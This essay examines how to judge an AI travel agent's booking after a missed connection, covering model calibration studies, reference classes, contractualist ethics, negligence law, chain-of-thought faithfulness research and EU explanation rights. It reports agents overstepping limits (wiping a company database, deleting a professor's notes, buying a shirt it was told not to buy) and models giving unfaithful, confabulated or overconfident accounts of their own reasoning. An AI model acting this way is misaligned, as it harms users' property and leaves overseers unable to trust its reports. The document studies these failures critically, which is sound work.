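Those systems can usually search for information, and models do much worse from memory. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, without letting them look anything up. On recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. A forecaster that ignored the questions and always gave the average rate would have scored 0.216. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. So when an assistant quotes a risk without having looked up any delay records, it may know little more than how often people miss flights in general.

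Scores also vary a great deal between models, so a firm can't assume that its model is calibrated just because another one is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how sure they were of each answer. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five scored worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four answers at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

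When models predict their own success, they are badly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 programming tasks and then had the same models review the finished work:

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
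| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk. A second agent saw the finished code, found it plausible and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

Newer and stronger models have the same problem. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). For the 87 that remained after an audit, its estimated chance of success averaged 62%. It solved nine, or 10%, which is impressive mathematics, but its estimates were very badly calibrated. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

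Part of that gap probably comes from letting the model choose. People who pick the problems that look easiest tend to pick ones they have underestimated. Similarly, an assistant that compares thirty itineraries and books the one with the best estimated odds will tend to pick one whose odds it has overestimated, so the firm should expect the chosen bookings to go wrong somewhat more often than the assistant predicted.

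Overconfident numbers can still be useful for ranking. About 71% of the time, the model gave a higher chance to a conjecture it solved than to one it didn't. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' confidence scores can rank tasks but need correcting before anyone treats them as probabilities. The correction can be simple if a firm has kept its results. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical adjustment based on outcomes cut the average gap between confidence and success to 1 percentage point. Telling the model to look for bugs before it stated its confidence left a gap of 30 points.

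Forecasting a missed connection is more like forecasting a public event than a programming task, because the outcome depends on airlines and weather, and plenty of data exist. But the assistant needs a conditional forecast of how likely a miss is under each itinerary it could book. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI. They should be easier for flights than for elections, because a traveller's booking doesn't affect whether the plane is late.

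### Which flights count as similar

The 10% figure has to come from somewhere, usually from counting how often people missed similar flights. The set of similar cases is the *reference class*, and there is often more than one good candidate. Suppose the traveller flew on a Friday evening in January:

| Reference class | Misses | Rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45-minute connections at that airport last year | 2,000 of 20,000 | 10% | $150 |
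| The same connection on winter Friday evenings | 12 of 50 | 24% | $360 |

The booking is a good bet under the first class and a bad one under the second, and either class is defensible. The first has far more data, but most of it comes from days unlike the day of the trip. The second fits the trip better, but with only 50 cases the true rate could be anything from about 14% to 37%. There is no formula for choosing between them. A sensible forecaster would probably start from 10% and move some way towards 24%, because there is good reason to expect more delays on winter evenings.

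After the miss, each side can choose the reference class that favours it. The firm can quote the miss rate for all flights, and the traveller can keep narrowing the class until it contains only that flight on that day, which gives a miss rate of 100%. The best protection is to choose the class before the outcome is known, using the same rule for every booking, and write it in the decision record. If the record gives no class, a reviewer should work out the odds for each reasonable class and see whether the verdict changes.

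Good overall calibration can hide this problem. Suppose the assistant makes 200 bookings, states a 10% risk of a miss for each, and sees exactly 20 misses, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But if 50 of the bookings were for winter Friday evenings and produced 12 of the misses, those travellers faced a 24% risk and got a bad bet, while the other 150 faced about 5%. Li and colleagues found large differences of this kind in real forecasts. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport.

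### Reviewers who see only losses

Travellers who make a tight connection don't write in to ask why the assistant booked it, so a reviewer who reads the complaints will see only misses, whether the true miss rate is 10% or 30%. The reviewer also needs the number of bookings, because twenty complaints are what the firm should expect from 200 bookings but would be alarming from 60.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show how badly this can mislead people, using invented figures for AI that helps doctors read cancer scans. Of every 100,000 patients, 2,500 have a cancer that the doctor finds only because of the AI, and 1,000 have one that the doctor misses only because of the AI. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, but a correct diagnosis almost never does, so Lehner and Yeo suppose that hospitals notice 80% of the AI's harmful cases and 1% of its helpful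 ones. The hospitals would then know of 800 misses and 25 finds, or 32 harmful cases for every helpful one, even though the AI helped two and a half times as often as it harmed.

Lehner and Yeo also discuss Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023 a report found that its cars in San Francisco had caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's licence. Driving on with a person under the car looks more like a mistake than a reasonable bet that went wrong. Lehner and Yeo are right that one accident hardly changes the safety statistics, but a good average doesn't justify leaving a dangerous fault in place.

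To avoid the selection problem, a firm can take a random sample of all the assistant's bookings, including the successes, and review them in the same way. The sample should include some comfortable layovers, because an assistant that never takes a risk can waste a lot of money without causing any complaints.

### For whom the bet was reasonable

Even if the assistant had the odds right, the fifth question is still whose losses it counted. Across the 200 bookings, the policy gave the average traveller an expected gain of $150. But the 50 who flew on winter Friday evenings, a quarter of the total, had an expected loss of $60 each, while the 150 who faced the lower risk had an expected gain of about $220 each.

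Those 50 travellers could object on the basis of *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that, under this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it does to an individual, so many people's small gains can't be added together to outweigh one person's serious loss. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk before anyone knows who will lose (*ex ante*) or from the position of the person who does (*ex post*).

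*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) argues for judging a decision by the prospects it gave each person beforehand. In its main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), which examines the example in detail, values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The second vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child and the first is worth 8. If we consider only one child's interests, we choose the second vaccine, and the same reasoning holds for every child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that "we did what was in your own best interest".

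A firm can say the same to all travellers who faced the same 10% risk and stakes, including those who missed their flights. It can't say it to the 50 winter travellers, for whom the booking was a bad bet from the start, or to the colleague who loses $2,000 when the traveller doesn't arrive. The colleague had an expected loss of $200 and nothing to gain.

The firm might reply that it didn't know the winter flights were riskier. Frick accepts that there are justifiable limits on the resources people must put into learning about each case, but splitting a delay table by season takes almost no effort. Rüger thinks Frick's view gives ignorance too much weight, even when nobody can remedy it. Suppose doctors know that a vaccine will certainly fail 1,000 particular children, and then a computer fault destroys the list of their names. Frick's view forbids the vaccine while the doctors have the list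 but allows it once the list is gone, because each child again faces a one-in-a-thousand risk. Rüger doesn't see why losing the list should matter so much, since the vaccine would fail the same 1,000 children either way.

Someone who judges from the loser's position will say the firm knew that somebody would miss a flight. With 200 bookings at a 10% risk, the chance that nobody does is less than one in a billion. Each loser ends up $1,200 worse off, while a ban on tight connections would cost no traveller more than $300. Contractualists compare these complaints one at a time, so for them the $1,200 complaint outweighs any $300 one, and the firm should stop booking tight connections.

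That verdict is hard to accept, and the same reasoning would leave a million children paralysed in Frick's example. It would also rule out air travel, since falling debris will sooner or later injure somebody on the ground. Scanlon first held the ex post view but, as Rüger notes, later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's paper. He returned to the question of risk in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013). *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma. Judging by actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, but judging only by expected outcomes starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

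Endörfer's own objection to the ex ante view is that it could leave someone who is harmed with almost no compensation. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets nothing from air travel, loses an arm to debris from a plane. Beforehand, a one-in-a-million chance of receiving $500,000 is worth 50 cents. So on the ex ante view, an airline could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents and owe Jeb nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous. Suikkanen takes a middle position that counts both the risks people faced and the harms that occurred.

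Endörfer's objection seems right, but it doesn't follow that booking the flight was wrong. A firm can be justified in offering a bet and still owe something to the person who lost it. "It was in your interest when we booked it" is a good answer if the traveller says the assistant chose badly, but not if they ask for help with the hotel bill.

### What negligence law adds

Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men became paralysed after a hospital gave them a spinal anaesthetic in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Doctors had learned of this danger by the time the case came to court, but the Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody at the hospital could have known of it in 1947.

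In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand stated the test almost as a formula: someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Much the same test applies to the $15 lookup. An assistant that won't spend a few cents to avoid an expected loss of $15 has been careless, even if its guess about the odds was honest.

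Judges, juries and the experts who advise them know the outcome. Lehner and Yeo cite a malpractice suit over a cancer that a radiologist had missed on a scan. The defence argued that people could see the tumour only once they knew where it was, and that radiologists who said they would have spotted it were showing hindsight bias. The plaintiff still won more than $800,000. The award doesn't prove that hindsight swayed the court, because the tumour may have been visible without that knowledge. A fairer test would mix the scan with a few dozen others and give them all to radiologists who know nothing about the case.

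## Whether the AI's stated reasons are its real ones

A review can show that the tight connection was a good bet without showing that this is why the assistant booked it. The assistant will probably give the traveller a reason anyway, such as "I chose the cheaper fare because the risk of missing the connection was only 10%." That is a claim about how the assistant made its choice, and a language model can write it fluently whether or not it is true.

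### How a model accounts for its own actions

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text in its input. When the traveller asks why the assistant booked the tight connection, the input usually contains the conversation so far, any logs the system kept, and the question. The model then writes an answer that fits that input. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains that this answer is a new output that depends on the model's earlier output. It is not a trace of the internal activity that led to the booking.

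A log that holds only the traveller's request, a list of flights and a booking confirmation would look the same whether or not the assistant had weighed the risk. If the traveller asks for a reason, the assistant will probably give saving money, because that is the usual reason for booking a cheap flight.

The model might still have information about its reasons that an outsider lacks. When it rereads the original conversation, it repeats much of the computation it did the first time, so it could in principle report something that isn't in the log. Researchers call this *privileged access* and disagree about how much of it models have. A new copy of the model that sees only a summary of the booking lacks this advantage and can only guess at the reasons, as an outsider would.

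A model can produce a probability in the same way. If the traveller asks how risky the connection was, the model can write "about 10%" even if no number played a part in the booking. By then its input also includes the missed flight and an unhappy customer, and either could affect the figure. A reviewer can check by searching the log for where the number first appears. If it appears before the booking, next to a table of delays, it may have influenced the choice. If it first appears in the reply to the complaint, the firm should make clear that the estimate was made afterwards, even if it is accurate, by saying something like "about one traveller in ten misses this connection, though the assistant didn't check that before booking."

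People also invent reasons without knowing it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people in 1977 why they preferred one item to another. They gave plausible reasons that had not determined their choices. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which differs from lying because the speaker believes the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that someone can accurately report what they considered and still be wrong about how it affected their decision. An assistant might likewise have looked up the 10% figure but booked the flight for another reason.

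### Three errors and three confessions

In three incidents from 2026, agents explained their own errors. None of these errors was a reasonable bet that failed, but the agents' replies show how readily a model gives reasons and blames itself.

The least harmful one involved groceries. Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave an agent a photo of his shopping list, and it ordered four cartons of 18 eggs. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes what the agent wrote when Smith asked why:

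1. It had no good answer and could find no note explaining why it chose four cartons.
2. It had perhaps misread the line for eggs on the list.
3. After Smith replied that the list had no such line, it had added the eggs "without any reason, and that's on me".

The first answer was the best, because the agent had looked for a record and reported that there wasn't one. The second was a guess that Smith could disprove by looking at his list. The third was also unsupported, though it sounded humble. Something in the model's processing led to the eggs, even though there was no note explaining why.

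The second case is in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, though Dropbox still had copies. It told Baude that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness".

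"Carelessness" is a fair verdict on the deletion, since a careful assistant would not delete files to renumber pages, but it explains almost nothing to Baude. A person who admits to carelessness may remember being tired or in a hurry, whereas the agent had no evident way to observe its own level of care. It could have told him which command deleted the files, what it had expected the command to do, and whether it had checked for a backup. Those details would also help someone prevent a repeat.

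The most serious case was at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that a coding agent erased the company's database in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied only the model, although Mallett describes it as Cursor's operator. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

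According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it had done so to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and that it should have asked first or found a safer fix. The deletion was at best a bad gamble on a quick repair, because asking would have taken a minute and the customers' bookings were at stake.

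Crane could check most of this confession. The rules were in the agent's instructions, and its logs should have shown the deletion and the lack of a request. The motive is harder to verify. "To fix the credential mismatch" is plausible, but any capable model that read the same logs could have suggested it. One way to test whether the confession contained inside information is to give the logs to an unrelated model and ask it to explain what the agent did. If its explanation is just as good, the confession's first-person wording adds no information.

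*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age from written answers and had them explain their mistakes. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions, though some wrong guesses on such a task are presumably bad luck. One model opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user and used words such as "stereotyping" in 68 of them, apparently about its own reasoning. It described the bias most fluently and was also the model most affected by it. The study counted words, so it can't show what each model meant.

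If a model blames itself whatever happened, its self-blame is poor evidence of a mistake. Suppose a model apologises after 95% of its errors and after 90% of its reasonable bets that go wrong. A reviewer who thinks an error and a lost bet equally likely, and then reads an apology, should raise the probability of an error only from 50% to about 51%. (How people receive such apologies is a separate matter.)

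### Testing stated reasons

Because researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, they can instead plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models generally justified these answers with other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. This test resembles the booking case, where the influence might be a flight's position in the search results.

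Turpin and colleagues tested models that wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hints into questions for two such models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint's influence were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence of honesty.

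Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions, from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science, without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint. That made 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them, and Young measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in those cases:

| Group | Influence acknowledged |
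|---|---|
| Best model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Worst model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Sycophancy hints, all models | 53.9% |
| Consistency hints, all models | 35.5% |

Sycophancy hints suggest that the user favours an answer, and consistency hints suggest that the model has already given one. An assistant explaining its own booking to an unhappy customer faces both pressures. The best and worst models also differ greatly, and Young found that training methods and model family predicted the difference better than size did.

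The models also acknowledged the hint more often in their chains of thought (about 87.5%, by a keyword count) than in their final answers (about 28.6%). Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, the gap matters to the traveller, who usually sees only the final answer. Some of OpenAI's models, for example, hide their chain of thought from users, except perhaps in summary.

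The exact percentages depend on the method of measurement. When Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Planted hints are also unusual, because a model can use one without doing any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that chains of thought tend to be more faithful when a model needs them to get the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into written reasoning to see whether they change what follows, and likewise finds that the effect depends on the difficulty of the task. Multiplying 10% by $1,500 is easy, so an assistant could settle on the cheap flight first and then write out a sum that played no part in the choice.

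### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other experiments are more favourable to self-explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped another model predict the first model's later behaviour, and helped more than an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. So the explanations contained some information specific to the model that wrote them. For instance, if an assistant writes that it always avoids layovers under 40 minutes, that may help predict its next booking even if the rule played no part in the last one.

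*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter test. Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose things such as condos, refrigerators and holidays for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five features, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. In a separate session, the researchers asked the models how much each feature counted. The models' reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with about zero for models without this training. The reports were informative, but many individual ones must have been quite inaccurate. The models may also have learned facts about their preferences during training and recited them, without observing any decision.

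*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a negative result from an experiment in which models tried to work out their own *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether training can help models explain their own workings better, since the explanations they give under ordinary prompting may be unrelated to what produced the decision.

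Given these results, a model's stated reason is a lead for a reviewer to follow up. It shouldn't be presented to the traveller as established fact unless other evidence supports it.

### Does the real reason matter?

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* defends models on this point. It argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that make sense of the answer, not a list of internal activations, and that human brains can't report their own mechanisms either. On this view, the $150 calculation is a good answer for the traveller, no matter when the assistant came up with it.

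That is right if the traveller only wants to know whether the booking was sensible. But the traveller may also be deciding whether to use the assistant again. An assistant that weighed the risk will avoid the tight connection when the risk is 40%, while one that took the first search result will book it anyway, because its last good bet was luck. "We weighed the risk" is also false if nobody did. If the firm can't tell whether the assistant weighed the risk, it can say that the numbers support the booking but that it has no evidence the assistant checked them.

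The firm can often find out more by running the booking again with one detail changed. Suppose it gives the same model the original request and search results 50 times, and the model books the tight connection 48 times. The firm then changes the risk in the delay table from 10% to 40%, which raises the expected loss to $600, twice the saving. If the model now books the tight connection only three times, the risk affects its choices. If the model still books that connection 47 times, the stated reason is probably not the real one, and the firm could next try reversing the order of the search results.

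*From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that developers rarely build checks of this kind into agents' work. The test shows what tends to influence the model in that situation, but the original run could have been an exception. It also requires the same version of the model and a copy of everything the model saw, including pages that may have changed since.

### What a decision record should hold

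Both the review and the rerun depend on what the system saved before the outcome. For the missed connection, a useful decision record could be this short:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Time** | 9:02, one minute before payment |
| **Options** | Comfortable layover, or a tight connection for $300 less |
| **Odds** | 10% risk of missing the tight connection |
| **Source of the odds** | Last year's 45-minute connections at this airport: 2,000 missed out of 20,000 |
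| **Stakes** | About $1,500 for a miss |
| **What the user was asked** | "Would a late arrival cause you any problems?" "No." |
| **Reason for the choice** | The saving is larger than the expected loss of $150 |

The source matters as much as the number, because without it nobody can tell whether the figure came from a delay table or the model made it up. The user's answer matters because it shows whether the trip was routine or for the funeral. If the assistant didn't ask, the record should note that. A blank entry can reveal a mistake in time to prevent harm. If the grocery agent had needed to note which line of the list each item came from, it would have had nothing to enter for the eggs.

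Ordinary software should fill in as much of the record as possible. It can copy the prices, search results and times directly, so the model can't misreport them. It should also log each step the agent took, because the mistake may have been in an earlier search rather than the final choice. Only the model can supply the stated reason and, as with any chain of thought, that reason may not be what drove the choice. Writing it down beforehand proves only that it existed before the missed flight.

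Asking for a reason can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models risky choices and asked some of them for an explanation. A one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to the choices of a perfectly rational decider, while a full mathematical one often helped less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, however, became less rational with either. Recording a short reason may therefore improve the bookings as well as document them. But the firm should require one for every booking, because if it asks only during audits, the audited bookings won't be typical.

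### What payment records leave out

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task.

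Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents, creates records of the information that each participant saw. Luitel argues that a dispute like this one needs more:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to that task, which the user approves beforehand
- a link between the records of every company involved
- a check before each action
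- protection against undetected changes to the records

Payment systems have begun to combine these elements. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

A complete chain of this kind could prove that the traveller let the assistant spend up to $800 on a flight and that the assistant stayed within the limit. But none of Luitel's five requirements covers the flights the assistant rejected, the risk it expected or the source of that risk estimate. A firm could meet all five and still have no evidence that the tight connection was a reasonable bet.

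### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and two of its standards apply directly to explaining a bet that went wrong. Claude should be *calibrated*, which here means expressing no more and no less confidence than it has. It should also be *non-deceptive*, which rules out misleading people through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" as well as through plain falsehoods. Quoting correct odds to cover up a booking error would break that rule.

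In one of the constitution's examples, someone's pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and the owner asks Claude whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. It shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done.

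In that example the owner made the decision and bore the loss, so the remark about hindsight is kind. It is much less kind when the assistant made the decision and the traveller bears the loss, because the assistant is excusing itself. The remark may still be true, but the traveller needs evidence for it, such as the risk the assistant recorded before booking.

Another aim of the constitution is for Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. The experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how far one earlier model fell short of that aim. Askell and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that Claude may be uncertain whether its reports about itself match what is happening inside it. An honest explanation could include that uncertainty: "The log shows that I compared the fares, but I can't be sure that's why I chose this one."

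Under the constitution, Claude should "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes" and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or "self-flagellation". This fits the case of the deleted lecture notes, where the agent should have admitted and explained its error, but it gives Claude no reason to confess to a mistake it didn't make.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks models to be forthright about their actions, especially those that might surprise a user. They should summarise the main points and offer a more detailed audit trail on request. After a significant error, a model should acknowledge it immediately, then correct course or ask for guidance. A model should also agree with the user beforehand on what it may do, and OpenAI suggests recording the permitted tools, a deadline, a maximum cost and any further details. These entries would fit well into a decision record,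 although they cover what the model is allowed to do and not how likely its decision is to turn out well.

By default, models should also express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless the user or the developer asks for figures. An assistant that follows this default might record "a small risk of missing the connection", which nobody can later test against the outcomes of 200 bookings. A firm can fix this by telling the assistant to put a number in the record, whatever wording it uses with the traveller.

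OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec that adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Complaints often contain such premises. If a traveller writes "you were careless with my money", the model should check that claim before agreeing with it.

AI models don't always follow written guidance on how to behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of this kind and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can learn to give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. This is a particular danger with explanations because graders usually see only the text, so training can reward a convincing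 reason as much as a true one.

### What EU law requires

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and the explanation must describe how the decision was actually made. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is close to what the rerun test measures.

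Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly harmed by a decision that an organisation made using certain high-risk AI systems, in areas such as employment, credit and education. They can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that Article 86 depends on until December 2027 at the latest for these uses, which could delay the right in practice.

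Neither right is likely to help the stranded traveller. Flight booking isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and a court might well decide that a missed connection isn't serious enough for the data protection rule to apply. The firm would then have to explain the booking only if its contract with the traveller required it.

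## How to state the odds after the unlikely has happened

After a firm has checked a booking and found it sound, someone still has to tell the traveller who missed the flight what the odds were. "A miss was unlikely" and "about 10 in 100 travellers miss this connection" can describe the same risk, but people react to them differently. Psychologists have found that when an improbable event happens, a forecaster who called it "unlikely" loses more credibility than one who gave a number.

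### Volcanoes, floods and fires

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, ran three experiments on this. In the first, 291 people read about an erupting volcano and an expert's forecast of whether the lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. Each person saw one of four wordings:

- "unlikely"
- "20% likelihood"
- "unlikely (20% likelihood)"
- "20% likelihood (unlikely)"

Participants rated how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. Then they learned that the lava had gone past 3.5 kilometres and rated the expert again. Jenkins and colleagues averaged the knowledge and trust ratings into a credibility score and measured how far it fell.

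Before the outcome, the wording made no reliable difference to the expert's credibility. Afterwards the expert lost credibility with every wording, least with "20% likelihood" and most with "unlikely". "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than the number alone, but the version with the number first did not. People also judged the "unlikely" forecast to be the most incorrect, even though events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A second sample of 300 people showed the same pattern.

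The second experiment tested whether an expert can safely give a range. Its 243 participants read about a flood or a forest fire, with a forecast of "unlikely", "20% likelihood" or "10–30% likelihood". Again, "unlikely" lost the most credibility, and the single figure and the range did about equally well. In the third experiment, with 246 people, a narrower range of 15–25% made no significant difference either. Jenkins and colleagues had expected ranges to do better than single figures. They cite a 2010 experiment by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, in which people blamed a forecaster less for a terrorist attack if the forecast had been a range. The evidence on ranges is mixed, but none of these results suggests that an honest range does more harm than a single figure after the event.

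In the third experiment, people who were weaker with numbers judged the expert more harshly. There were weak signs of the opposite in the first experiment, and most of the participants were good with numbers, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. The wording had no overall effect on whether people would evacuate a city the next time or on how much they would pay for home insurance. A traveller might think slightly better of an assistant that gave a number but still stop using it.

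### Which way a phrase points

Jenkins and colleagues explain their results by *directionality*, which is whether a phrase about probability draws attention to an event happening or to it not happening. "Unlikely" and "doubtful" point towards the event not happening, while "likely" and "a small chance" point towards it happening. A friend who says there is "some chance" of coming to dinner and one who says it is "doubtful" may have the same probability in mind, but the host will probably set a place only for the first. Numbers usually point towards the event happening, though low ones are ambiguous. So when the lava arrives, it contradicts people's expectations more sharply if the forecast was "unlikely" than if it was "20%".

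Some readers also take "unlikely" to mean "impossible". In earlier experiments, researchers showed people a chart of how far floodwater might spread and asked them to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". People tended to choose a distance beyond any shown on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant a 0% chance. Putting a number before the word, but not after it, nearly eliminated this effect.

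A simpler explanation is that people just like numbers, in which case a forecaster who uses them should always seem more credible. If directionality is the cause, a forecaster who uses words should seem more credible whenever events go the way the words pointed. Collins and Mandel (2019) compare the two explanations in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*.

In their first experiment, 258 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said that it was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. In the story, people who got a low forecast stayed out and people who got a high one invested. They then learned what the stock had done and rated the forecast's accuracy, the adviser's share of the credit or blame, and their future trust in the adviser. A second experiment repeated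 this with 601 people and used 25% and 75%. The table gives the advantage of the better format in standard deviations:

| Forecast | What the stock did | Format with more credibility | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rose | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low | Fell | Words | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High | Rose or fell | No difference | – | – |

Directionality predicts this pattern. "Likely" and "70%" both point towards the event, so it makes sense that the format didn't matter for high forecasts. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), an earlier paper by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, also found that numbers helped only with low-probability forecasts.

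In the second experiment, Collins and Mandel also asked people how clearly the adviser had recommended buying or not buying the stock. The adviser had made no recommendation, but people read one into the forecast. The clearer the recommendation seemed to them, the more credibility the adviser gained if it worked out and lost if it didn't. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for how clear the recommendation seemed, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome was almost unrelated to credibility.

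That is awkward for an AI assistant, because booking a flight is about as clear a recommendation as one can make. The traveller has seen the assistant act on the odds, however it worded them, so numbers may protect it less than they protected the stock adviser. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts keep forecasts and advice separate, using numbers for the forecast and open argument for the advice. For the missed connection, the assistant would state the 10% risk as a number, then separately give the $300 saving as the reason for accepting it.

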